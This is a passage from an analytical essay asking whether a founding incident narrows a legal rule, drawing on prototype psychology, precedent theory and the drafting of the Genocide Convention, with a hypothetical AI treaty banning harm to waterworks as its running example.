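Mazur and Vollhardt (2016), in *The Prototypicality of genocide*, applied the same theory to genocide, which has a powerful public image and, unlike burglary, a treaty definition. Their first two studies, one with students and one with community members, found that people regard some features of genocide as more central than others. The next two found that this shared prototype affects how people mentally process the category. In the fifth, people read about mass violence and said how they thought other countries should respond. Across the studies, the more closely a description matched the prototype, the better people remembered the case and the more they supported measures to prevent or stop the violence, including political and military intervention.

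This extends Smith's result from verdicts to action. A government may accept that a definition covers a case of mass violence and still do little because its voters do not see the case as a true example. If that happened often enough, the feature those cases lacked would in practice become a condition of the rule. However, the studies do not show that one event created the prototype. Whether the Holocaust narrowed the legal definition of genocide is a separate, historical question.

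### More than one picture

The results so far are easiest to explain if everyone has a single picture of each crime in mind. Smith's method may have encouraged that impression, because she wrote the stories herself and varied the number of typical features in each. The psychologists Finkel and Groscup instead had people write their own crime stories. They found three or four prototypes for each crime, and these tended to be extraordinary cases.

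For *The psychology of telling murder stories*, Wiener, Richmond and colleagues (2002) interviewed 76 citizens who were eligible to serve on juries in death penalty cases. Each imagined a first-degree murder and described the events that led to the killing. The researchers grouped the stories statistically by the elements they contained and identified at least three shared types. They concluded that people do not store crime stories as simple prototypes.

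Narrowing should be less severe when people have several pictures of a category. A juror whose idea of burglary included both the thief in the night and the vengeful ex-employee would have had no trouble classifying Art's case. People can form different pictures of murder because they have met it in countless news reports, novels and films, but a newly banned type of AI incident might have happened only once. The finding that people's prototypes are extraordinary is also less reassuring, since it suggests that the cases people keep in mind are the ones that stood out.

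### Concepts that widen

Other experiments show the opposite change, in which a concept widens. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. Participants who kept seeing blue dots at the same rate didn't change their standard.

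The effect appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also appeared in less trivial judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last of the seven studies, people acted as an ethics board and ruled on 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

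This suggests that a successful red line might widen by itself. If AI systems stopped damaging waterworks, officials might start to regard a two-hour interruption in the water supply as a serious breach. But when Levari and colleagues reversed the experiment and made blue dots more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue. If serious AI incidents became frequent, officials might likewise come to ignore cases that would once have alarmed them. The rule would then cover less in practice, for reasons unrelated to the details of the first incident.

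The participants in these studies were also placing things on a single scale, from purple to blue or from ethical to unethical, rather than applying a definition with several conditions. Their cut-off on that scale moved, but a similar shift might not remove a condition from a definition. For example, someone who gradually counts smaller breakages as "damage" may still insist that something has to break.

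Rarity does not always widen a concept. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the widening effect with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In those tasks, people become more reluctant to call a doubtful item a target. Someone who searches thousands of mostly harmless reports for one dangerous AI failure might show either effect.

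*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Haslam distinguishes vertical creep, which adds milder behaviour to a concept, from horizontal creep, which adds new kinds of behaviour. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept later crept vertically to include a single unkind act, and horizontally to include shunning a colleague or harassing someone online.

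Fearnley and Habli start from the common safety engineering definition of a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers traditionally concentrated on direct, immediate and often physical harm, such as burns, broken bones and ruined equipment. In discussions of AI, the meaning of "safety" has since expanded horizontally to include systemic injustices, such as biased hiring, and risks of human extinction. It has also expanded vertically to include milder effects on mood and mental wellbeing.

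This is evidence against any general claim that harm concepts stay tied to their first examples. People who talk about AI safety seem to have had little difficulty dropping the expectation of physical damage. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to AI systems' ability to cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. This mechanism differs from the one in the dot experiments, where the concept grew because its instances became rarer.

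Their evidence comes mostly from research papers, government publications and statements by institutes, so it shows more about how people discuss safety than about what the law requires. Technical standards still use the older concept. One of them, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems, and companies often use it as evidence that they have met legal requirements. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Governments that agree with him might insist on a narrower definition in a binding treaty than they accept in a declaration.

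### Do lawyers do any better?

Smith's mock jurors were psychology students who read a few sentences about each crime and decided alone. Smith acknowledges that real trials are longer, with conflicting evidence, and that the feature-by-feature correction might have less effect there. The work of a judge or a treaty lawyer is even less like the experiment. Judges apply the same definitions repeatedly and usually have to explain in writing how the facts meet each condition, a task close to the one Smith's 20 checkers did so well on.

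In *Does Exposure to Preparatory Work Affect Treaty Interpretation?*, Shereshevsky and Noah (2017) tested whether students on international law courses and international law experts could ignore a treaty's drafting history when they were not allowed to use it. Reading this material changed how the students interpreted the treaty, but Shereshevsky and Noah found no such effect among the experts. This matters because an interpreter would find the photographs of the wrecked pumps in the drafting history, which includes minutes and earlier drafts.

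This is only one study, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *Experimenting with International Law*, examined whether the drafting history caused the differences in the experiment and whether people would behave the same way outside it. They found many strengths in the study and suggested how later studies could give more confidence on both points. Ignoring a document may also be easier than ignoring a mental picture. A lawyer knows which pages are the minutes and can put them aside, but may not notice that her idea of an "attack" comes from one event.

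Expertise does less to stop moral views from affecting judgment. In a series of online experiments, 166 international law experts judged whether a lawyer had drawn a true conclusion from a human rights treaty. As the treaty's wording became less explicit, fewer experts accepted the conclusion that citizens can vote unless they have spent 15 years or more abroad. But most accepted the conclusion that women can vote, however little the text said. More than 1,400 lay people responded in much the same way. An expert appalled by the hospital deaths might therefore accept a broad reading of "damage", which would work against narrowing the definition.

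Neither set of experiments gave experts a definition and then both typical and atypical cases, as Smith did with students. Without that comparison, her 39% is a poor guide to what an international court would do. It may be a better guide to what people do before any court is involved, such as ministers deciding whether to accuse another state, and the journalists and voters who press them. Most of these people will never read the definition, and in Smith's experiment the students who hadn't heard it convicted in only 22% of the atypical burglaries.

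## How far does one decided case limit the next?

Suppose the treaty after the waterworks disaster had been much vaguer, banning AI systems that "gravely harm the public", and had set up a tribunal to settle disputes. The tribunal hears the waterworks case first and finds a breach. A few years later it hears the case of the scrambled hospital records, and the government responsible argues that the ban doesn't apply because nothing broke.

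The two cases differ, but this helps the government less than it might hope. The judges in the first case decided that one set of facts was a breach, and they didn't decide whether any other facts would be. Their ruling narrows the ban only if someone infers from it that different facts are allowed.

Courts in common law countries generally have to follow the earlier decisions of higher courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where the cases are only similar. Since no two cases match in every detail, "the same" has to mean the same in the respects that matter, and lawyers need a way to identify those respects.

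### Material facts

In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed that the principle of a case, its binding part or *ratio decidendi*, consists of the facts the judge treated as material and the decision the judge based on them. He did not trust the rule the judge announced. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons for this distrust: the judge may state no rule, a rule that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and the judges in an appeal may state unrelated rules.

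Goodhart presumed that facts about person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge says otherwise, so the waterworks ruling would not depend on which town lost its water, and probably not on whether 60 people died or 55. But if the judges gave no reasons, or did not separate the material facts from the rest, he counted every fact in the record as material unless it was obviously irrelevant. The more material facts a case has, the narrower its principle. So a tribunal that describes a disaster at length without explaining which facts mattered will set a narrow precedent, even if the judges did not intend to.

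People can agree on which facts of a case were material and still describe them more or less generally. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), Britain's House of Lords held that a manufacturer could be liable to a woman who said she had found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. The material fact could be described as a snail in a bottle, something harmful in a drink, or a hidden defect in any product. A few years later, a man in Australia sued the makers of woollen underwear that had given him a severe skin disease. The makers pointed out that the ginger beer had been sealed and the underwear had not. The judges answered that the earlier decision had depended on the product reaching its user with the same defect it had when it left the factory, and not on the seal.

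The judges in the underwear case had only one famous example, but they still recognised that one of its features was incidental and discarded it. The tribunal could likewise treat the pump as incidental if it describes the breakdown as the failure of something people need to stay alive.

Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, argue that logic can't pick the right description of what a past case decided. Their example is *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives. The Court may have recognised a right to use contraception, or a wider right to make decisions about having children. Both descriptions fit what the Court did, but the choice between them affects later cases on abortion. Consistency with past decisions is therefore too weak a requirement to determine the next one.

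Justice Antonin Scalia had proposed, as a neutral method, using the most specific level at which a relevant tradition protects the claimed right or denies it protection. Tribe and Dorf reply that this only hides the judge's values. But they think judges can generalise without simply imposing their own preferences, because a typical opinion shows which facts the court thought essential. How far a case limits the next one therefore depends heavily on how the first court explains its decision, and two formal models make it possible to calculate how much.

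### Counting what one ruling settles

The philosopher John Horty developed these models from work on computer systems that reason about legal cases. Each represents a case as a set of factors, which are relevant facts that favour one side or the other. Let F be the factors in the decided case that favour a breach, A the factors against, and R the reason the court gave, which may be all or part of F. F′ and A′ are the corresponding factors in a new case, and ⊆ means "is contained in".

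- **Result model.** The court must find a breach if F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A. The new case has everything that favoured a breach last time, and nothing against a breach that the old case lacked.
- **Reason model.** The court must find a breach if R ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A. The new case needs to contain only the stated reason, again with no new factor on the other side.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the result model as *a fortiori* reasoning, in which every difference between the cases must leave the new one at least as strong as the old. Under the reason model, a court that finds a breach has ranked R above everything in A. It would reverse that ranking if it later cleared someone in a case that contained R and nothing beyond A on the other side. When the stated reason includes all of F, the two models give the same answer.

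*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the reason model with trade secrets. A rival obtained a company's secret by deceit. The company had taken security measures, but it had also told outsiders the secret, and the information was available elsewhere. The court ruled for the company and gave the deceit as its reason. If a later case has the same facts, except that the company told nobody, the court must rule for the company again. Suppose instead that another rival bribes an employee to get a secret that anyone could have worked out by taking the product apart. The court did not compare those two factors in the earlier case, so it may decide either way. Liu and colleagues give such cases a third value, a question mark, alongside "plaintiff wins" and "defendant wins".

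Four factors in the waterworks case favour finding a breach: physical damage, many deaths, a state operator and a single event. One factor counts against it, which is that the operator had tested the system beforehand. Suppose that in every later case, prior testing is again the only factor against a breach. Each of the four factors in favour can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the tribunal's stated reason includes k of them, the other 4 − k can vary, so the ruling settles 2^(4−k) combinations.

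| Stated reason | Settled as breaches | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 1 | 15 |
| Any three of them | 2 | 14 |
| Any two of them | 4 | 12 |
| "Many deaths" alone | 8 | 8 |

How far the ruling reaches depends on the reason the judges give, even if the facts and verdict stay the same. If they cite all four features, the ruling settles only cases just like the waterworks. If they cite only "many deaths", it also settles the hospital case, where 60 people died although nothing broke, and it would cover a private company that did the same.

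A short reason can still be a poor one. "Many deaths" would not settle the case of the second waterworks, where the pumps broke but only three people died. "Physical damage" would settle that case but not the hospital's. For a ban meant to protect essential services, a better reason might be a feature that nobody listed, such as the loss of the service itself.

The models also depend on people first deciding which factors matter, for example that a state operator counts towards a breach and the time of night is irrelevant. Each factor is then either present or absent. When the system wears out pumps in 200 towns and one person dies in each, the tribunal may see many deaths or 200 separate cases of one death. The formula doesn't settle which, so the tribunal still has to decide how generally to describe the facts.

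A tribunal can depart from the first decision if the new case includes a new factor favoring the other side. If an operator shut its system down within a minute of the first alarm, the tribunal could find that this outweighs even many deaths, since the first judges never considered it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* mentions a stricter model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. Under that model, the early shutdown would make no difference. Whether this strictness is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the judges who decided the first case.

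### From open to lawful

The waterworks ruling does not make anything lawful in any of these versions. The tribunal has not ruled on the 15 (or eight) open combinations. Treating them as permitted means wrongly inferring "without all four there is no breach" from "all four features together make a breach". That mistake is easy to make when the waterworks is the only breach that comes to mind. A government's legal adviser can truthfully write that no tribunal has ever found a breach where nothing broke. This sounds like a statement of the law, but after only one ruling it is almost no evidence that such conduct is lawful.

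The mistake can seem to have some support in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers often take this to mean that states may do whatever no rule forbids. But in the hospital case a rule exists, and the dispute is about what it covers. The *Lotus* presumption might give the government an argument for reading that rule narrowly, but it does not make the first ruling a decision in the government's favour.

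Criminal law is different. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused, and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy. If crossing a red line carried a prison sentence, a defendant whose conduct the definition didn't clearly cover would have a strong claim to go free. These rules are justified because people should be able to know in advance what they can go to prison for. But they also make a narrow first ruling matter more in a criminal court than in a dispute between governments.

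A second ruling can make one feature of the first case a condition of the ban, which the first ruling can't do alone. Suppose the tribunal gave all four features as its reason in the waterworks case and then clears the government in the hospital case. It has now held that prior testing outweighs many deaths, a state operator and a single event combined. To stay consistent, it must also clear the operator of a tested system in any case with no physical damage and only some or none of those three features. Together with the hospital case, that covers all the combinations without physical damage, which are eight of the 16. Physical damage has therefore become a condition of the ban, at least for systems tested beforehand. Of the other eight combinations, the waterworks ruling settles one and seven are still open.

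So one acquittal in a serious case can exclude far more than the founding ruling did. The reason given in the founding ruling can also limit later acquittals. If the judges had given "many deaths" as their reason, they could not have cleared the government in the hospital case without contradicting themselves.

Courts can also narrow a rule by *distinguishing* an earlier case, which means adding a condition that keeps the old rule from applying to the new facts. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, described two limits on this. The court may only add restrictions to the rule, and the restricted rule must still justify the result in the original case. Every added condition must therefore be one that the original incident meets. For example, a court that wanted to avoid applying the waterworks rule could limit it to cases where something broke, because something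 broke in the original incident. It couldn't limit the rule to cases where the operator skipped its tests, because the original operator hadn't skipped them.

Horty has shown that a precise version of these limits is equivalent to his reason model. In that version, the court needs a new factor on the government's side to distinguish the hospital case, and the absence of broken machinery isn't enough. Real courts are less strict, and a judge who wants to excuse the government will probably find something to call a new factor.

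### Rubenfeld's asymmetry

The American constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld makes a similar distinction between what people included in a rule and what they left out. His book *Revolution by Judiciary* (2005) tries to explain how the US Supreme Court can keep overturning settled readings of the Constitution while still claiming to interpret it. According to Powell's *Grand Visions in an Age of Conflict* (2006), Rubenfeld divides the historical understandings of a constitutional provision into Application Understandings, which are beliefs about what the provision covers, and No-Application Understandings, which are beliefs about what it doesn't cover. In his theory, judges must honour the core Application Understandings, which are the provision's paradigm cases, but may abandon the No-Application Understandings.

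Americans originally understood the guarantee of free speech to forbid censorship and prosecutions for seditious libel (criticism of the government), but not to protect blasphemy. The Supreme Court has built its doctrine around the forbidden prosecutions and long ago dropped the belief about blasphemy. Similarly, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection was certainly meant to outlaw the "black codes" that Southern states passed to restrict freed slaves. Its ratifiers did not think it outlawed segregated schools, but the Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that it did.

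On this theory, a rule must always cover its founding incident, but the incident does not limit what else the rule can cover. The tribunal could never read the ban to exclude the waterworks. But if the delegates had all assumed that the ban did not cover scrambled data, their assumption would not bind anyone. Rubenfeld also allows later events, such as *Brown*, to become paradigm cases. He gives them nearly the same standing as the originals, so the Court would need compelling reasons to undo them. A first famous breach could therefore become a paradigm case even for a red line that governments had written before any disaster.

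Paulsen (2006), in *How To Interpret the Constitution (and How Not To)*, thinks Rubenfeld made the whole structure up. He objects that the theory gives no criteria for working out what a provision means, and that asking whether a provision "applies" is too crude because many texts allow a range of readings. A number of the Court's conservative rulings since 1990 depart from the pattern, and Paulsen also complains that Rubenfeld counts this against the rulings rather than the theory.

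Paulsen would rely on what the words meant to informed readers when they became law. Rubenfeld (2006), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that words alone settle too little. If judges may ignore what people at the time thought "equality" covered, a Marxist judge could find that it rules out private property. Concrete cases limit how judges can read a general word. Rubenfeld also corrects Paulsen on *Blaisdell*, a 1934 decision in which the Court upheld a state law giving mortgage borrowers more time to pay. *Blaisdell* is perhaps the one modern case in which the Court openly abandoned a paradigm case. Paulsen reported that Rubenfeld accepted the decision, but Rubenfeld's book says that if the decision did abandon a paradigm case, it "is wrong and should be overturned".

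Powell is more sympathetic. He finds the historical pattern convincing, although he rejects Rubenfeld's philosophical argument for it, which depends on comparing a nation's commitments with a person's. He also discusses the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky's objection that paradigm cases leave judges too much freedom. Rubenfeld concedes that different judges will draw different principles from the same paradigm case, and that five justices can change its basic meaning at any time. Powell replies that this is true of law in general. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that a paradigm case doesn't guarantee a wide reading, because judges are free to keep old exclusions as well as to ignore them.

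The theory is harder to apply to treaties, because a state may have signed only on the condition that something was excluded. Suppose one government signed the AI ban only because all the parties agreed that it did not cover attacks on data. That agreement is a No-Application Understanding, and Rubenfeld's method would let judges discard it. But the Vienna Convention requires judges to read a treaty in context, which includes any agreement about it that all the parties made when they concluded it. Judges have much less reason to follow an assumption that the delegates never discussed.

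### The World Court

Most of this theory assumes that courts have to follow precedent, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, does not have to. Under article 59 of its Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. If the ICJ had decided the waterworks case, its ruling would not strictly settle even one of the 16 combinations. A second disaster with identical facts would be a new case, and the judges could in theory decide it the other way.

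In practice, judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would almost certainly not disregard an earlier decision. Article 38 of the Court's Statute lists judicial decisions as a subsidiary means of determining what the law is, and the ICJ constantly cites its own judgments. In a 1998 judgment in a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria, it accepted that it could not hold Nigeria to decisions in earlier cases, but said the real question was whether there was cause not to follow their reasoning. In 2008, in a case between Croatia and Serbia, it stated that it would not depart from its settled case law without very particular reasons.

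A state that never appeared in the waterworks case would therefore be free to argue that the ICJ had decided it wrongly, but its lawyers would probably argue instead that their own case was different. The same habit would protect a mistaken acquittal. If the ICJ cleared the government in the hospital case, article 59 would let any other state reopen the question of physical damage in a case that the court had jurisdiction to hear, but that state would have to persuade the judges to depart from their own reasoning.

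## Did the Holocaust narrow the legal meaning of genocide?

Genocide seems a likely example of a legal definition narrowed by its founding incident, because few legal terms are so strongly associated with a single event. Most people who hear the word think of the Holocaust, and a refugee from the Nazis coined it. He published a much wider definition four years before states agreed on theirs, so it is fairly easy to see what they left out.

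### Lemkin's definition and the treaty's

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who fled Poland in 1939, introduced the word "genocide" in his book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He used it to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, and he thought mass killing was only one way of doing this. He listed eight techniques: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral.

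The historian Moses argues in *The Holocaust, Genocide, and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem* that Lemkin chose this breadth partly for tactical reasons. The Western public cared little about the murder of the Jews and thought of Nazi crimes as crimes against all the occupied nations. A concept that also covered the closing of Czech schools and the plunder of Polish forests could win Christian support for a law that protected Jews. Lemkin borrowed much of the argument from the Polish government in exile, which had described even the cancelling of citizenship as one of a series of measures to destroy the nation.

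So the wide and narrow definitions of genocide both came from the same war. Lemkin based the wide one on the whole Nazi occupation of Europe, while most people now associate genocide with the extermination camps.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948. Under article II, genocide is any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part:

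- (a) killing members of the group;
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- (c) deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction;
- (d) imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
- (e) forcibly transferring its children to another group.

| Element | Lemkin, 1944 | Convention, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | National, religious, racial | National, ethnic, racial, religious |
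| Culture | Attacks on language, schools and art count | No such act on the list |
| Livelihood | Economic ruin counts | Counts only as part of acts (a) to (e), mainly (c) |
| Intent | For some offences, attacking people because of their group is enough | Intent to destroy the group |
| Setting | Mainly occupation, though Lemkin also wanted protection in peacetime | Peace or war |

Political groups appear in neither column. They entered the definition in 1946 and left it two years later.

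### Nuremberg

Lemkin wanted prosecutors to charge the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg with genocide. Martin (2026) recounts in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the prosecutors preferred crimes against humanity, a concept Hersch Lauterpacht had built around atrocities against individuals. In the indictment, they used the word "genocide" only as a description within the count of war crimes. They explained it as the extermination of racial and national groups, which was already much narrower than Lemkin's eight techniques. The judges did not use the word in their 1946 judgment.

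The tribunal's charter required a link between crimes against humanity and the war. The judges would not count the persecution of German Jews before September 1939 because they did not think the prosecution had proved that link. War, a feature of the founding incident, had become a legal condition, though the incident was not the reason. Without the link to war, foreigners might have had grounds to judge how a government treated its own citizens. During the negotiations over the charter, the chief American negotiator, Robert Jackson, remarked that minorities sometimes suffered unfair treatment in his own country too.

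Cuba, India and Panama took the matter to the General Assembly, which unanimously passed a resolution in December 1946. The resolution called genocide a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups, and it mentioned "racial, religious, political and other groups". The 1948 Convention then made genocide a crime in peace as well as war. Governments had seen an incidental link to war become a legal condition, and they removed it within two years.

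The drafters also left out other features of the Holocaust, which counts against the view that they simply described it. The Nazis ran a state, but article IV of the Convention covers private individuals as well as rulers and public officials. Although the Nazis meant to kill every Jew they could reach, the Convention requires only an intent to destroy part of a group, and killing is only one of the five acts it lists.

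### What the drafters took out

Lemkin and two other jurists, Vespasian Pella and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, helped the UN Secretariat write the first draft in 1947. It covered physical, biological and cultural genocide, and it protected political groups. The three disagreed about cultural genocide, which Pella and Donnedieu de Vabres thought stretched the concept too far, and about political groups, which Lemkin doubted were permanent enough to belong. The second draft kept both, though a committee of seven states voted only four to three to keep political groups.

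The General Assembly's legal committee debated that draft in the autumn of 1948 and in October voted 25 to 16, with four abstentions, to drop cultural genocide. The Danish delegate thought it disproportionate to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty. Other delegates had their own countries in mind. The Swedish delegate pointed out that Sweden could be accused over converting the Sami to Christianity. The Brazilian delegate worried that minorities would use the provision to resist assimilation in countries built on immigration. The New Zealand delegate noted that even a UN body might be guilty, because it had criticised tribal structures in Tanganyika as an obstacle to progress.

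The committee restored one element of cultural genocide to the text when it voted 20 to 13, with 13 abstentions, for Greece's proposal to include the forcible transfer of children. The Nazis had taken foreign children they considered racially valuable and given them to German families, so a detail of the founding incident may have helped to widen the text.

The committee first voted to keep political groups among those the treaty would protect, by 29 to 13 with nine abstentions. About six weeks later it reopened the question and removed them, by 22 to 6 with 12 abstentions. Opponents argued that membership of political groups was too changeable, and that governments dealing with subversion at home would refuse to ratify a treaty that protected such groups. The United States had supported including them but gave way so that more states would join.

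The committee also voted 29 to 5, with eight abstentions, to reject a Syrian proposal to cover measures that force people to abandon their homes. The Allies had approved the transfer of millions of Germans out of eastern Europe only three years earlier, and hundreds of thousands of Palestinians had lost their homes in 1948, the year of the vote.

### Moses's argument

Moses argues that the 1948 Convention redefined genocide to resemble the Holocaust more closely, and that the Holocaust then became the ideal type of genocide. People who wanted the world to recognise a later atrocity had to present it as another Holocaust. The governments responsible answered that they were suppressing a rebellion or preventing secession, whereas the Nazis had killed Jews as an end in itself, so violence with a political purpose came to look like something other than genocide.

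Moses (2022), in *Fit for Purpose?*, attributes much of the narrowing to the words "as such". In his reading, they require a perpetrator to attack a group purely because of its identity, so violence for national security doesn't count. He thinks this is why scholars of genocide left out the Nigeria-Biafra war and American conduct in Vietnam. These scholars also never included the famines of China's Great Leap Forward, which killed up to 45 million people between 1958 and 1962.

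But the same chapter offers a rival explanation. Moses argues that states shaped the law in their own interests, and that genocide is hard to prove because they wanted to keep their right of self-preservation intact. Between the wars, lawyers had discussed how to protect all civilians from bombing and blockade, and draft rules of 1923 would have banned air raids intended to terrorise them. Moses also blames Lemkin for ignoring these debates and concentrating on ethnic hatred. If he is right about Lemkin, part of the narrowing happened in Lemkin's own 1944 definition, even though it now looks broad.

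Moses's reading of "as such" conflicts with *Niyitegeka*, in which the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda held in 2004 that these words do not prevent a conviction when the perpetrator also had other motives. Someone who destroys part of an ethnic group to win a war can therefore be guilty of genocide. Moses's claim about public opinion is better supported. Mazur and Vollhardt's experiments also found that people support intervention more readily when a case looks typical. Martin likewise describes the Holocaust as the public standard for genocide, although the law requires neither its scale nor any killing at all.

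### Did the Holocaust cause the omissions?

Of everything the drafters left out, cultural destruction comes closest to meeting all four requirements for a case of narrowing. The Holocaust involved physical destruction, and the Convention requires an act from a list that almost entirely concerns physical harm and the prevention of births. The Danish delegate's comparison with gas chambers is the kind of record the test requires. The Convention's purpose is less clear. If it is to preserve groups, a group whose language and religion have disappeared is arguably gone, even if all its members are alive. But 25 governments evidently did not accept that purpose or did not want to accept it.

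The record is also mixed. Sweden, Brazil and New Zealand gave reasons unrelated to the camps, and Denmark itself ruled Greenland. The Nazis had also destroyed much culture, so delegates who judged what counted as genocide by comparison with the Holocaust were choosing one part of what the Nazis did.

The record does not support the claim that the Holocaust led to the omission of political groups. The 1946 resolution and both drafts included them, and all three came after the Holocaust. Worry about ratification had grown between the October and November votes, while nothing about the Holocaust had changed. The best evidence for the claim is a Soviet submission that tied genocide to Nazism and similar racial theories, which would make race essential to the crime. But the Soviet government had killed a great many people as class enemies, so it had an obvious reason to prefer that theory. Several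 Latin American and Middle Eastern states also wanted political groups left out.

The definition's omission of forced expulsion is even harder to attribute to the Holocaust. The Nazis expelled people on an enormous scale, so a definition modelled on their conduct would have been more likely to include expulsion.

Most of the remaining techniques on Lemkin's list disappeared before any vote. The Secretariat reduced the eight techniques to three, and economic destruction survived only where it threatened people's lives. Lemkin's "moral" technique, which included supplying Poles with cheap alcohol and encouraging them to gamble, probably had little chance of being included in any treaty. It is hard to blame the Holocaust for these losses without a recorded reason for them.

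On this evidence, self-protection explains the votes better than the Holocaust does. Delegates could respectably cite the Holocaust as a reason for leaving cultural genocide out of the definition, and some may have believed that argument, but many had other reasons to vote the same way.

### Slow killing and unfamiliar acts

The first international court to convict anyone of genocide did not narrow the Convention to cases like the Holocaust. In *Akayesu* (1998), the tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a Rwandan commune. The judges held that rape could be an act of genocide because it causes serious bodily and mental harm, and that it could also be a way of preventing births.

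The *Akayesu* judges had difficulty classifying the Tutsi as a protected group, since Tutsi and Hutu shared a language, a religion and a culture. They concluded that the drafters had meant to protect any stable and permanent group. Later judges were reluctant to go so far beyond the four listed kinds of group, and the phrase would not cover political parties anyway. Still, the *Akayesu* judges had no trouble recognising genocide in a case without camps or gas chambers.

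*Akayesu* also interprets article II(c) as covering methods that do not kill people immediately but are meant to destroy them physically eventually, such as a starvation diet, systematic expulsion from their homes, or cutting medical care below the minimum. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the group died out. This provision fits the Holocaust too, because hundreds of thousands of Jews died of hunger and disease in the ghettos. The drafters' wording here reflects the Holocaust itself, which was broader than the popular picture of it.

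So gradual harm can be genocide, but only if the victims belong to a protected group and somebody intended to destroy that group. A government that starves peasants of every ethnicity through a reckless farm policy meets neither requirement, even if 45 million people die.

The case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, shows how much a genocide charge depends on evidence of intent. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court left genocide out of his arrest warrant because an intent to destroy was only one of several reasonable explanations for the violence in Darfur. The appeals judges ruled that this standard was too demanding for a warrant. In 2010, a second warrant included genocide under article II(c), on evidence that government forces had contaminated wells and driven people from their homes. This was far from a finding of guilt, because a warrant requires only reasonable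 grounds.

### The only reasonable inference

The ICJ applies a stricter standard. Governments rarely announce that they intend to destroy a people, so judges usually infer intent from a pattern of conduct. They establish what the forces did, then ask whether an intent to destroy the group is the only reasonable explanation. The claim of genocide fails if, for example, a plan to drive people out would explain burned villages equally well.

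In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court accepted that mass killings had taken place across Bosnia, but found genocidal intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court found that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured Croats, acts listed in article II, but thought they had wanted to force Croats to leave rather than destroy the group. It rejected both Croatia's claim and Serbia's counterclaim.

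The Court also held in these cases that the intent must be to destroy a group physically or biologically. The demolition of a mosque can therefore be evidence of an army's intent, but it isn't an act of genocide in itself. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Deen-Racsmány, 2026) traces this reading of intent to the criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

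Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes the Court's approach as structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare. The judges in *Bosnia* cited *Corfu Channel* (1949), a dispute about British warships that had struck mines off Albania, for the rule that such grave charges need "fully conclusive" evidence. This suggests that the strict standard came from that earlier dispute rather than from judges waiting for another case as clear as the Holocaust.

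Under this test, genocide may still be easier to prove in cases that resemble the Holocaust. The Court does not need to infer intent from conduct if there is convincing proof of a general plan, and the Nazis left an unusually large archive. Intent is harder to prove when a government destroys a group without writing much down.

### Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reported that this was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for genocide. According to a guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted that at least 10,000 people had died, more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh, and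 about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed.

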